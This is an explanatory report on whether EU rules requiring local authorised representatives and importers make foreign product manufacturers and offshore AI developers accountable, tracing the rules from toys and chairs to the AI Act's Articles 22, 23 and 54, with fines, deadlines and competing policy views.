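# Can mandated local representatives make offshore AI developers legally accountable?

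## What authorised representatives and importers are

An authorised representative is a person or company in the European Union (EU) that a manufacturer appoints in writing to carry out specified legal tasks for it. An importer is a person or company in the EU that first puts a foreign manufacturer's product on the EU market. EU law forbids the sale of many kinds of foreign goods unless a representative, an importer or, failing both, a warehouse business in the EU answers to the authorities for the product. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the role of representative to cover foreign developers of high-risk AI systems and of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The arrangement comes from the law on toys, machines and other physical goods, where its workings are easiest to see.

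It exists because a regulator's powers mostly stop at the border. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, national bodies that check products on sale and can order a business to correct, withdraw or recall them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation, each authority works within its own country. An inspector in Rotterdam can open boxes in a Dutch warehouse, send the contents to a laboratory and order the owner to stop selling, but has no right to enter a factory in Shenzhen. The factory may ignore a letter, and a fine against it is hard to collect unless it keeps money or goods in Europe.

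Under Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, a business may place certain products on the EU market only if some business in the EU is responsible for a short set of tasks concerning them. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2025) calls this second business the responsible economic operator and explains that it gives authorities someone who can receive their requests and help get a faulty product corrected.

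### One doll and the businesses around it

A product's legal manufacturer is whoever makes it, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. If a Hamburg toy company orders a plastic doll from a factory in Shenzhen and prints its own logo on the box, the Hamburg company is the manufacturer, even though the factory made the doll. German authorities then have a manufacturer in their own country to hold responsible. Holding the manufacturer responsible is harder when a Shenzhen firm sells the doll under its own brand.

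Suppose a wholesaler in Lyon buys a container of these dolls and resells them to shops. The wholesaler is the importer because it places the dolls on the market, meaning it is the first to supply them in the Union in the course of business, even if it supplies them for free. The shops are distributors, which pass a product along the supply chain without being its manufacturer or importer.

Now suppose the Shenzhen brand sells the doll directly to a parent in Lyon through a website. EU law treats the doll as available on the Union market if the seller directs its activities to an EU country. General product safety law has a matching test, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) list delivery areas, languages, currency and means of payment among the signs of such targeting. The parent is not an importer, because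 they are buying for their family and not supplying anyone else. The sale therefore has no importer, the one business through which inspectors used to be able to reach foreign goods.

A fulfilment service provider may fill the role instead. This is a business that offers at least two of four services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching) for goods it does not own. The definition excludes postal and parcel carriers, so if the doll is posted directly from Shenzhen, only an authorised representative can satisfy Article 4. Without one, the sale is unlawful and the authority has no responsible operator in the Union to contact. The website that hosts the offer does not automatically take on the role. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, complains that online marketplaces are not economic operators under product legislation, which can make it hard to find out who is responsible.

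Under Article 4, the role can be filled by a manufacturer in the Union, an importer if the manufacturer is outside the Union, a representative whose mandate covers the tasks, or a fulfilment service provider if the Union has none of the others for that product. Article 4 does not list distributors.

### What each business must do

Toys have their own safety directive. For consumer goods without one, such as furniture, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), sets out the duties. For a child's chair from the same Shenzhen firm, the "technical documentation" in the table is a file that describes the chair and analyses its risks.

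| Business | Before the chair goes on sale | If the chair proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Designs and makes a safe chair; analyses the risks; writes the technical documentation and keeps it for 10 years; marks the chair with an identifying number and a name and address; supplies instructions | Corrects, withdraws or recalls it; warns consumers; informs the authorities |
| Importer | Makes sure that the chair is safe and that the manufacturer has done the risk analysis, documentation and marking; adds its own name and address; keeps a copy of the documentation for 10 years | Informs the manufacturer and the authorities; makes sure that consumers know; takes the corrective measures itself if the manufacturer has not |
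| Distributor | Checks the markings, contact details and instructions | Informs the manufacturer or importer, and the authorities; makes sure that someone takes corrective measures |
| Fulfilment service provider | Keeps internal procedures for product safety | Cooperates with the authorities |
| Authorised representative | Performs the tasks in its mandate; keeps internal procedures for product safety | Informs the manufacturer; reports corrective action to the authorities if the manufacturer has not; cooperates with them on request |

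These are the duties of each role alone, and whichever business is also the responsible operator has further tasks. Even so, an importer's duties go well beyond a representative's. An importer that learns the chairs' legs are splintering must stop placing the chairs on the market, and must run the recall itself if the Shenzhen manufacturer does nothing. A representative with only the minimum mandate must tell the manufacturer about the problem.

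### The mandate

The mandate is the written contract that appoints the representative and lists its tasks. Under Article 10 of the GPSR, it must at least allow the representative to do what the table's last row describes and to give an authority, on a reasoned request, everything needed to demonstrate that the product is safe. The parties can add other tasks. If the representative is to serve as the responsible operator, the mandate must also cover the Article 4 tasks. An authority can demand a copy of the mandate.

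The manufacturer remains responsible for making the product safe. Article 9 of the GPSR puts that duty on the business that controls the design, and a representative in Dublin has no say over which glue or screws the factory in Shenzhen uses. If a manufacturer could transfer the duty, it could also free itself of any obligation by choosing a company with no engineers and no assets to take it on. A representative acts on the manufacturer's behalf for specified tasks, mostly handling documents and correspondence.

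Article 5 of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires representatives to have "the appropriate means to be able to fulfil their tasks", but sets no minimum for staff, capital or insurance. In its guidelines, the European Commission adds that a representative should have the practical and administrative capacity to do the job, and "probably" enough command of the languages that the relevant authorities use. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, has called for minimum quality criteria.

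### The tasks in Article 4

Return to the doll, and suppose a French authority finds a banned softener in the plastic. The name and postal address of the responsible operator must be on the doll, its packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document, so the authority knows where to write. Under Article 4(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the business at that address must:

- verify that the manufacturer has drawn up the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity (a formal statement that the product meets EU rules), keep the declaration for the authorities, and ensure that they can get the documentation on request;
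- answer a reasoned request with all the information needed to demonstrate conformity, in a language the authority can easily understand;
- inform the authorities when it has reason to believe that the product presents a risk;
- cooperate with them, which includes making sure that someone takes the necessary corrective action immediately or, if that is impossible, reduces the risk.

Verifying the documents is a light duty. A representative can meet it by confirming that the declaration and the documentation are in the file. This part of Article 4 does not require it to test the doll or repeat the factory's tests.

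The duty on corrective action is heavier, at least on paper. For products under the GPSR, where the same tasks apply, the European Commission's checklist includes the instruction "do it yourself!" for a responsible operator whose manufacturer has not acted. An importer can empty its own warehouse and write to the shops it supplied. A representative that never handled the goods can warn the public, but it depends on the manufacturer for sales records, replacement products and usually the money to fund a recall.

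### Online sales and Article 16

In 2017 the European Commission proposed extending the duty to almost all products under common EU technical rules, except cosmetics, medical devices and energy-related products, which already had a responsible person in the Union. Parliament and the member states cut the scope to products under 18 laws, after weighing the risks, the number of breaches and whether a product sold mainly through physical supply chains. Article 4 took effect on 16 July 2021 and was aimed mainly at online trade. Goods shipped in containers usually had an importer without a law requiring one, but parcels sent directly to buyers did not. World Footwear's *Coalition urges EU to strengthen marketplace accountability* (2026) reports that about 5.9 billion low-value e-commerce parcels entered the Union in 2025. However, products with no technical law of their own, such as chairs and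 gym weights, could still arrive without a responsible operator.

Article 16 of the GPSR closed that gap from 13 December 2024. It applies the Article 4 tasks to consumer products under the GPSR, regardless of sales channel, and calls the business that performs them the "responsible person". Where the product's risks make it appropriate, the responsible person must also regularly check that the product matches its technical documentation and carries the right markings, contact details and instructions. An authority can ask for documented evidence of those checks. The checks come closer to examining the actual chair than anything in Article 4, although the words "where appropriate" leave room to do little for a low-risk product.

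The doll does not get these regular checks, because Article 16 does not apply to products under a technical law such as the toy directive. Articles 19 and 20 do cover it. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, Article 19 requires an online offer to show the responsible person's name and postal and electronic addresses. Article 20 requires a responsible person who knows that a foreign manufacturer's product has caused an accident to ensure that the authorities are told.

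The GPSR also covers software. In guidelines that do not bind the courts, the European Commission interprets "product" to include intangible items, and mentions apps and chatbots. On that reading, a foreign company that offers a chatbot to European consumers may need a responsible person under ordinary product safety law, for risks not covered by more specific EU law.

A draft European Product Act would make online marketplaces responsible for checking the products they offer to EU consumers, according to *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026).

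### Stock and contracts

A product's packaging can name both its importer and its authorised representative, and an authority can write to either, but the two have different things to lose.

The Lyon wholesaler has paid for its container of dolls. If the authority orders them off the market, the wholesaler is left with stock it cannot sell and shops that want refunds, and it must try to recover the loss from its supplier in Shenzhen. So it has a commercial reason to ask for test reports before it pays. The fulfilment warehouse is less able to judge the dolls and has less money at stake, but it at least stores them where an inspector can find them.

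A representative may have little more than an office, a letterbox and a folder of documents. It earns a fee for providing an address and answering mail. If regulators issue an order against a product, its representative may lose only one client. Member states can fine representatives and other businesses for breaching their duties under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), but they can collect only what the company is able to pay. EU medical device law is stricter with representatives.

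This contrast holds for typical businesses, but the legal definitions do not guarantee it. An importer is whoever makes the first supply, and a company with hardly any assets can do that. A representative can also be a large firm with engineers on its staff. Still, a foreign seller that wants to satisfy Article 4 as cheaply as possible will try to contract with a representative before it looks for a wholesaler to buy its goods.

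### Three meanings of "accountable"

Claims that a local representative makes a foreign company accountable can mean quite different things. Three words keep them apart here:

- **Reachable** means that someone in the EU answers the regulator. The French authority writes to the representative in Dublin and receives the doll's test file.
- **Enforceable** means that orders and fines take effect. The authority orders a recall, and the dolls come back from the families who bought them.
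- **Liable** means that injured people can obtain compensation. The parents of a child who choked on the doll's eye win damages and actually collect them.

Article 4 mainly serves the first purpose, and it can fail even at that. The European Commission reports that when authorities checked 215 online offers from outside the Union in 2023, only 31 could be considered compliant. Even a representative that replies promptly and honestly may be unable to recover any of the dolls. An authority can also stop new sales without a representative by ordering a marketplace to remove the listing, which the marketplace must do within two working days. But this does nothing about the dolls already in people's homes. Article 4 also gives the parents no claim to damages, so they need a separate liability law and a defendant with money or insurance.

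## What the AI Act requires of foreign developers, their representatives and importers

The AI Act takes most of its roles from product law but renames the manufacturer the "provider". A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. Article 2 applies the Act to providers wherever they are based, so a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

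The article that governs that appointment depends on whether the developer supplies an AI system or a general-purpose model. A system is a finished tool that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and Article 22 applies if the Act classes it as high-risk. A model is the trained component inside, which many systems can share, and general-purpose models fall under Article 54. As Friedl explains in an analysis for the law firm Taylor Wessing, a high-risk system either belongs to a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or serves one of eight sensitive areas, including education and employment. An ordinary chatbot usually does neither, so its foreign maker needs a representative only for the general-purpose model that runs it.

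The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of Articles 22, 23, 54 and 101 unchanged. It postponed the high-risk rules, made more breaches subject to fines and gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, more power over AI systems. It also removed AI in machinery from the scope of Articles 22 and 23, and machinery law will cover it instead. For AI in other regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it will limit because a product's own safety law already protects people equally well. These may include the duties of representatives and importers. Medical devices are an obvious candidate because the law on them has its own, stricter rules on representatives.

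### Article 22: representatives for high-risk systems

A foreign provider must appoint, in writing, a representative established in the Union before making a high-risk system available there. Article 22 allows no substitute, so a provider that has importers still needs a representative, whereas the law on dolls accepts an importer or a warehouse business instead. *Recital 82* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that digital products reach customers in different ways and that authorities need a person in the Union who can supply compliance information "under all circumstances".

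The European Commission's *Article 22*, on its help site for the Act, lists what the mandate must empower the representative to do:

- verify that the provider has drawn up the declaration of conformity and the technical documentation, and has carried out the right conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements);
- keep those documents, any certificate and the provider's contact details at the authorities' disposal for 10 years after the system goes on the market;
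- give an authority, on a reasoned request, everything needed to demonstrate conformity, including the system's automatic logs if the provider controls them;
- cooperate with authorities, in particular to reduce the risks that the system poses;
- register the system in the EU database where the Act requires it, or check the details if the provider does the registering.

The logs, which have no counterpart in the doll's test file, can show what a hiring tool did with particular applicants in a particular week. An investigator can learn far more from them than from a description of the design. But they are usually stored on the provider's servers, and the representative can hand over only what the provider allows it to have. Article 22(2) requires the provider to "enable" the representative to do its job but, like the rules on goods, sets no minimum standard for the representative itself.

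The mandate must also let authorities address the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider on all questions of compliance, so the provider cannot object that an authority wrote to the wrong company. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the market surveillance authority why.

### Article 23: what importers must verify

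The AI Act extends the importer's role from goods to AI systems. A Munich software company that buys licences for a Canadian diagnostic program and is the first to sell them in the EU, under the Canadian firm's name, is an importer. A hospital that subscribes through the Canadian firm's own website is a deployer, because it only uses the program.

Before the Munich firm sells its first licence, it must verify that the Canadian provider has carried out the conformity assessment, drawn up the technical documentation and appointed a representative. It must also check that the program carries its CE marking (the provider's sign that the product meets EU rules) and comes with the declaration of conformity and instructions for use. Under *Article 23*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the importer must hold the system back if it has sufficient reason to think the system breaks the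 Act or comes with falsified papers. If the system presents a risk, the importer must inform the provider, the representative and the authorities. It must also put its name and address on the system or its documents, keep copies of the certificate, declaration and instructions for 10 years, and make sure authorities can get the technical documentation.

Because the importer must check that the provider has appointed a representative, a provider that sells through a Munich firm cannot skip the appointment without the firm also breaking the law by going ahead. The importer of a child's chair must take corrective measures itself if the manufacturer has not. Article 23 places no such duty on AI importers, but it does require them to cooperate with whatever action the authorities take.

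### Why a general-purpose model has no importer

The Act's definitions of "provider", "authorised representative" and "placing on the market" mention both AI systems and models, but its definitions of "importer" and "distributor" mention only systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the 2026 amendments kept this difference.

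Suppose a Berlin company pays for online access to an American model and builds a legal-advice tool on it. The company is the provider of the tool and answers for it, but the model has no importer. If the model's developer has no establishment in the Union, its Article 54 representative is the only person there whom the Act obliges to answer for the model itself.

The Berlin company can still complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts reports from businesses that build on a model and believe its provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, for example by failing to appoint a representative. A business that depends on the model for its own product may be reluctant to complain.

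### Article 54: representatives for general-purpose models

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative's duties resemble those in Article 22, but it deals mainly with the AI Office. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it keeps the technical documentation and the provider's contact details available to the AI Office and national authorities for 10 years after the model's release. On a reasoned request, it must supply whatever is needed to demonstrate compliance. It must also cooperate when authorities act against the model, including when the model is part of someone else's system. The AI Office and national authorities can write to the representative instead of the provider.

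Article 54 requires representatives to verify much more than Article 22 does. An Article 22 representative confirms that certain documents exist and that an assessment took place. An Article 54 representative must verify that the provider has fulfilled "all obligations" in Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55. Article 53 covers technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's label for the most capable general-purpose models, and requires their providers to assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model among those dangers.

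To verify that a laboratory had properly tested for loss of control, a small compliance firm in Brussels acting as its representative would need the internal test results and someone able to judge them. Friedl notes that the task can demand access to a wide range of internal documents. The Act does not settle how thoroughly the representative must check, so a firm could interpret the duty as asking for the safety report, confirming that it has a chapter on each required subject, and filing it. The thoroughness of the check matters because the representative's most drastic duty depends on what it finds.

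The representative must terminate the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is acting contrary to its obligations. It must also immediately inform the AI Office and give its reasons. The words "has reason to consider" make it harder for a representative to avoid this duty by ignoring evidence. For example, a representative that reads in the newspapers that its client hid a serious incident cannot argue that nobody formally told it. The product law covering goods such as dolls and chairs has no comparable duty. Representatives under that law must pass on what they know, but they may continue to work for the manufacturer.

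A representative must end its mandate when the provider breaks the law, so the AI Office loses its contact on the same day it receives the warning. Article 54 sets no deadline for appointing a successor and does not specify who keeps the required 10-year records in the meantime. The provider is then also in breach for having no representative, but that adds little pressure on a company that was already ignoring its other duties. The representative must also give up a paying client on its own judgement, without an order from the AI Office.

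### The open-source exemption

Article 54(6) exempts some models from these requirements. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and information about its architecture and use. An open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, is therefore not exempt if its licence forbids redistribution.

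Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the lighter treatment of open developers by their lack of control. A developer that has given its weights away can no longer decide who uses them or for what, so the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. There is also a practical reason, since much of a representative's work is supplying information, and an open developer has already published part of it.

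The exemption does not apply if the model presents systemic risk, and the control argument helps to explain why. A developer that releases the weights gives up control over later use, but it still controlled what went into training, which dangerous abilities it tested for, and whether to release the model given what it found. Those choices matter most with a very capable model, and an outsider who downloads and tests the model cannot recover the developer's own records of them. Teichmann gives the trigger as training that used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer knows whether it has passed that figure. Under the Act, passing it creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest.

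Article 22 has no open-source exemption. The Act does not apply to many open-source systems, but it does apply to those placed on the market as high-risk, so a foreign developer of a hiring tool must appoint a representative even if the tool is free and open-source.

### Fines

| Who | Duties | Who can fine them | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Article 16 | National authorities, or the AI Office for most systems built on the provider's own model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
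| Article 22 representative | Article 22 | National authorities | The same |
| Importer of a high-risk system | Article 23 | National authorities | The same |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The Act's rules on such models | The Commission | The same |
| Article 54 representative | Article 54 | Nobody, under Article 99(4) or Article 101 | None set |

The top three rows come from Article 99(4), which Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower. The 2026 amendments extended this concession to somewhat larger firms. The lower maximum makes a fine a much weaker deterrent for a typical representative. A firm with a turnover of €400,000 risks at most €12,000 under this provision.

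The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, names only providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the rules, withholds documents, gives misleading answers, fails to take a measure the Commission has requested or refuses access for an evaluation. Article 99(4)(b) does cover representatives, but only those under Article 22. An Article 54 representative that loses the file, ignores the AI Office's letters or keeps a mandate it should have ended therefore faces no fine set by the Act itself.

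Friedl treats both kinds of representative as open to fines under Article 99(4)(b), but that provision refers to Article 22, which suggests that it does not cover representatives for models. Article 99(1) is a better basis for fining them. As amended, it requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators", and the Act counts authorised representatives as operators, including those for models. A member state might therefore set its own fine for a negligent Article 54 representative. The representative's lawyer would certainly object that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so a national authority would be punishing a firm for how it dealt with the Commission's investigation.

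A useless representative can still harm the developer. The AI Office may send its request to the representative instead of the developer, and the Commission can fine the developer if the request goes unanswered.

A model provider that fails to appoint a representative faces the fine under Article 101. For a high-risk system, the missing representative is a formal breach under Article 83, and authorities can restrict or prohibit the system if the provider does not correct the breach. Whether the provider can also be fined is less certain. Friedl again cites Article 99(4)(b), but that provision covers the representative's duties, and the duty to appoint one belongs to the provider. Article 16, which lists the provider duties subject to the €15 million ceiling, does not mention the appointment either. Any fine would therefore have to rest on national penalty rules under Article 99(1), except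 for systems that the AI Office supervises, where the new Article 75c attaches fines to a breach of any applicable provision. All these fines go to public budgets, and people harmed by a system must claim compensation under other laws.

### When the duties apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 54 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
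| 2 December 2027 | Articles 22 and 23 for systems in the eight sensitive areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 22 and 23 for AI in regulated products |

For its first year, Article 54 was binding, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the original Act, Article 22 would have applied to hiring and education tools from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

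The Act treats older high-risk systems more leniently than older models. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, lawfully selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A foreign provider could therefore sell one copy of a tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without a representative, provided it does not change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

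### A US laboratory with an Irish subsidiary

Suppose a San Francisco laboratory offers Europeans a chatbot that runs on its own general-purpose model. Article 54 applies even if the laboratory does not sell access to the model separately and the model never leaves its servers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a provider that builds its model into its own system and offers that system in the EU has also placed the model on the market. The exception for models used in purely internal processes does not cover a public chatbot.

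Whether a representative is required depends on which company is the provider. If the San Francisco parent markets the model under its own name, the provider is established outside the Union and must appoint a representative. The Dublin subsidiary is a natural choice, but it becomes the representative only once it has received and accepted a written mandate. If the Dublin company has the model developed and markets it under its own name, the provider is established in the Union and Article 54 does not apply.

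Whether the parent or its Dublin subsidiary is the provider may affect the fine. Article 101 bases the maximum fine on the provider's worldwide turnover, so a parent with sales of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. If the subsidiary is the provider, lawyers could argue over whether the whole group's sales count or only the subsidiary's. Article 99(4) refers to an "undertaking", which in EU competition law can include a whole corporate group, but Article 101 does not use the word.

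The subsidiary also matters for inspections. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has supervised systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as this chatbot. Its inspectors may enter the investigated operator's business premises in the Union, copy its records and ask its staff for explanations. If the Dublin subsidiary runs the European service, inspectors will have staff to question and records to copy. A laboratory that has only hired a representative may have nothing in Europe beyond the compliance file.

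### A foreign start-up selling a hiring tool

A 15-person company in Toronto sells a program that ranks job applications. Recruitment is one of the Act's sensitive areas, so the program is high-risk, and from 2 December 2027 a new version needs a representative before its first European sale. The company signs a mandate with a compliance firm in Tallinn, which checks that the required documents exist, keeps them for 10 years and handles the program's entry in the EU database.

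An employer in Madrid subscribes on the Toronto developer's website. This sale has no importer, because the employer is a deployer. If a rejected applicant complains, the Spanish authority can ask the developer's representative in Tallinn for the documentation and the logs. The representative has the documentation but must get the logs from the developer.

Suppose a Warsaw software dealer is the first to offer the program in the Union, still under the Toronto company's name. The dealer is then an importer and must check for itself, among other things, that the Tallinn mandate exists. If it sells the program under its own brand, it becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

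With a turnover of €2 million, the start-up risks a fine of only €60,000 at most for breaching the provider duties in Article 16. If it built the program on another company's model, it must also have a written agreement with that company about information and technical access. The Omnibus added breaches of this duty to the list in Article 99(4). National authorities can therefore fine a large foreign model developer over a small customer's product, under an article that otherwise has little to do with models.

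### A Chinese laboratory releasing open weights above the threshold

A laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and publishes the weights for free download. It also sells access to the model, so the release is part of a business, and the Act counts free supply as placing on the market. The open-source exemption does not apply because the model poses systemic risk. The laboratory should have appointed a representative before releasing the weights, and the representative should have verified that the laboratory had assessed and reduced the risks.

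If the laboratory in Hangzhou appoints no representative, the Commission can still fine it over the original model, but has nobody in Europe to send the fine to. A French company that downloads the weights and builds a customer-service tool on them is the provider of that tool, not of the model. A German hosting firm that offers the same weights to its clients is neither an importer nor a distributor, because those roles exist only for AI systems, not for models. Either company might become the provider of a new model by training the weights further, but Teichmann describes the point at which this happens as one of the Act's significant grey areas.

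If the laboratory does appoint a representative, the AI Office has a contact address and a file of documentation. If the representative later discovers that the risk assessment was never done, it must resign and explain why, but its resignation does not remove the copies of the model weights that people have already made.

If the laboratory had trained a model below the threshold and released it under a fully open licence, it would not need a representative. It would still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, but nobody in the Union would be obliged to answer enquiries about either.

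## Three views on whether a local representative creates accountability

A local representative gives European authorities someone to contact, but people who deal with such firms disagree about how much more it does. The EU legislator and the Dutch medical device inspectorate treat the representative as part of enforcement because it keeps the documents and has its own legal duties. Consumer organisations and many trade associations object that the arrangement often leaves nobody accountable for a product in practice. They want duties to fall on whoever controls access to buyers. Other observers focus on what a regulator can take away from the developer. They expect a developer that owns nothing in Europe and can do without the European market to comply only when it chooses to.

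These positions overlap. BEUC wants a responsible business in the EU for every product, and the scholars who stress bargaining power also praise the duty to appoint a representative. They disagree mainly about what makes a foreign company change its behaviour.

### The representative as an essential link

Foreign manufacturers of medical devices need a representative in the EU before their devices can be sold there. The Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ) supervises the representatives based in the Netherlands. IGJ's *Authorised representatives of medical devices do not always meet the basic requirements* (2024) describes the representative as the foreign manufacturer's gateway to the whole European market and "an essential link" in keeping devices safe. The main reason it gives is that EU inspectorates do not directly supervise manufacturers outside the Union.

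Suppose a Dutch inspector doubts the safety of an insulin pump made in Seoul. Without a local representative, the inspector can only write to the manufacturer, which may not reply. If the manufacturer has a representative in Utrecht, the inspector can visit that firm's office and ask for the mandate, the technical documentation and proof that somebody checked the documentation. If the proof is missing, the representative has itself broken the law, whether or not the pump is faulty, so the inspector can act against it without first establishing what happened in the Seoul factory. The Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) has warned or fined representatives that did not correct their failings at once.

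One representative can also act for any number of manufacturers, and IGJ reports that some cover more than 50,000 devices. This suits an inspectorate with a small staff, because improving one representative's procedures affects every product it covers. But it is unclear how closely anyone can check that many devices.

The EU took the same approach in the AI Act and went further for general-purpose models. Representatives for these models must check their clients' compliance and report breaches, so on paper they do much more than receive correspondence.

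Representatives can also matter to individuals, who need somewhere to send requests, such as asking a company to delete their data. Article 27 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires many foreign companies to name a representative. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, launched without one. Luxembourg's data protection authority warned that this made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*).

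IGJ's inspectors found several offices that appeared to be postal addresses with no employees present, and representatives that held the right documents but could not show that they had verified them. IGJ concluded that too many representatives treated their legal duties as minimum administrative requirements. It told them to take the role more seriously and announced closer supervision. EuroCommerce (2025), which speaks for retailers and wholesalers, also wants better representatives. It would go further than IGJ by having the EU certify them and consider giving them more duties.

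### When a third party can prevent wrongdoing

The best-known theory behind this hope comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he considered when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from but might be able to prevent. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He called it "gatekeeper liability" when a private party can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. He noted that, in most settings, third-party liability supplements the punishment of the wrongdoer.

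Such a third party must be able to detect the wrongdoing and refuse help that the wrongdoer needs, and it must lose more by helping than by refusing. A company's auditor meets these conditions reasonably well, because it sees the accounts, the company needs its signature, and investors may sue it if the accounts turn out to be false. A representative that a developer chooses and pays meets each condition less well.

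**Detecting a breach.** The developer holds all the test results, training records and incident reports that would show that a frontier model is unsafe or wasn't properly tested. A representative sees what its contract and its client allow, although a good contract can allow a lot. One representative that IGJ inspected had direct access to the manufacturer's computer system and could see every device it was responsible for. An AI developer could give its representative similar access to its evaluation records.

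Access helps only if the representative understands what it finds. The compliance officers IGJ assessed all had the required education and experience on paper, but their knowledge was often not enough to do the job well. Judging whether a laboratory has adequately tested a model for loss of control is probably harder than judging a file on bandages, and far fewer people can do it.

The AI Act's duty to end the mandate lets the representative refuse to help, but the model keeps running after the representative resigns. The developer can sign with another firm the next day, and Article 54 does not require the new firm to ask why the old one left. An auditor's refusal is more serious because the client needs a signature that other reputable auditors may also withhold, while a developer needs only a willing company with an EU address.

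The representative's resignation is more useful as a warning, because the representative must give the AI Office its reasons. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) describes a similar proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, who would have other gatekeepers report to regulators, as the rules against money laundering require. The regulator must still act on the warning to stop any misconduct.

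**A representative can lose more by obeying the law than by breaking it.** Suppose a compliance firm with a turnover of €400,000 represents makers of high-risk AI systems, and one client pays it €20,000 a year. The firm discovers that this client has skipped a required assessment, and the law requires the firm to resign. The AI Act's maximum fine for a firm of this size is €12,000. Even if the authorities were certain to catch it, the firm would be €8,000 better off saying nothing and keeping the client for another year.

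A representative gains by staying silent whenever its fee is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. With a €20,000 fee and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed €200,000 before resigning becomes cheaper. A representative for a general-purpose model faces no fine under the Act itself, so its expected penalty may be close to zero.

Besides any fines, a representative may lose other clients if regulators distrust it, and its directors may simply want to obey the law. EU medical device law adds a heavier threat by making representatives liable alongside manufacturers. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), a paper on American corporate law, criticises public enforcers for going easy on companies that relied on outside experts. It argues that enforcers should give credit for such advice only if the experts face "a meaningful threat of liability or at minimum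 transparency". By the same reasoning, a developer should get little credit for its representative's approval if the representative risked nothing and the AI Office cannot see what the representative checked.

A developer can also appoint its own European subsidiary. The subsidiary may have property it could lose, as well as engineers and access to internal records, which would help it detect a breach. But its parent appoints its directors and can replace them, so it is unlikely to resign in protest. An outside firm is freer to resign but usually knows less, so neither fits the theory well, although the law allows both.

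### Duties for whoever controls access to buyers

BEUC is much more critical of local representatives than the Dutch inspectorate is. BEUC's *EU must step up its efforts* (2026) says that a representative provides accountability in theory, but "in practice the concept does not work", which makes it hard to identify who is responsible and make them follow the rules. BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, wants online marketplaces to become liable when nobody else ensures that a product is safe.

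In July 2026, 88 associations from industry and civil society made a similar case to Stéphane Séjourné, an Executive Vice-President of the European Commission. BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* (2026) reproduces their text. They complain of "a fundamental accountability gap" because many products have no identifiable business in the Union that authorities can hold responsible. Authorities must rely largely on notifying platforms of bad listings after the fact.

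The associations want to require platforms that host sellers from outside the EU to make sure, before a product goes on sale, that another business in the Union has ensured the product's compliance. If a platform could not show that such a business existed, or if nobody could trace the business, the platform would become the responsible operator itself.

This default rule is the main attraction of the proposal. Under present law, a missing representative is mainly a problem for the authority looking for one. The associations' rule would make it a problem for the marketplace, giving the marketplace a commercial reason to look for the representative before the authority did. It would matter little if a seller in Shenzhen hired a new representative every month, because the marketplace would remain the same.

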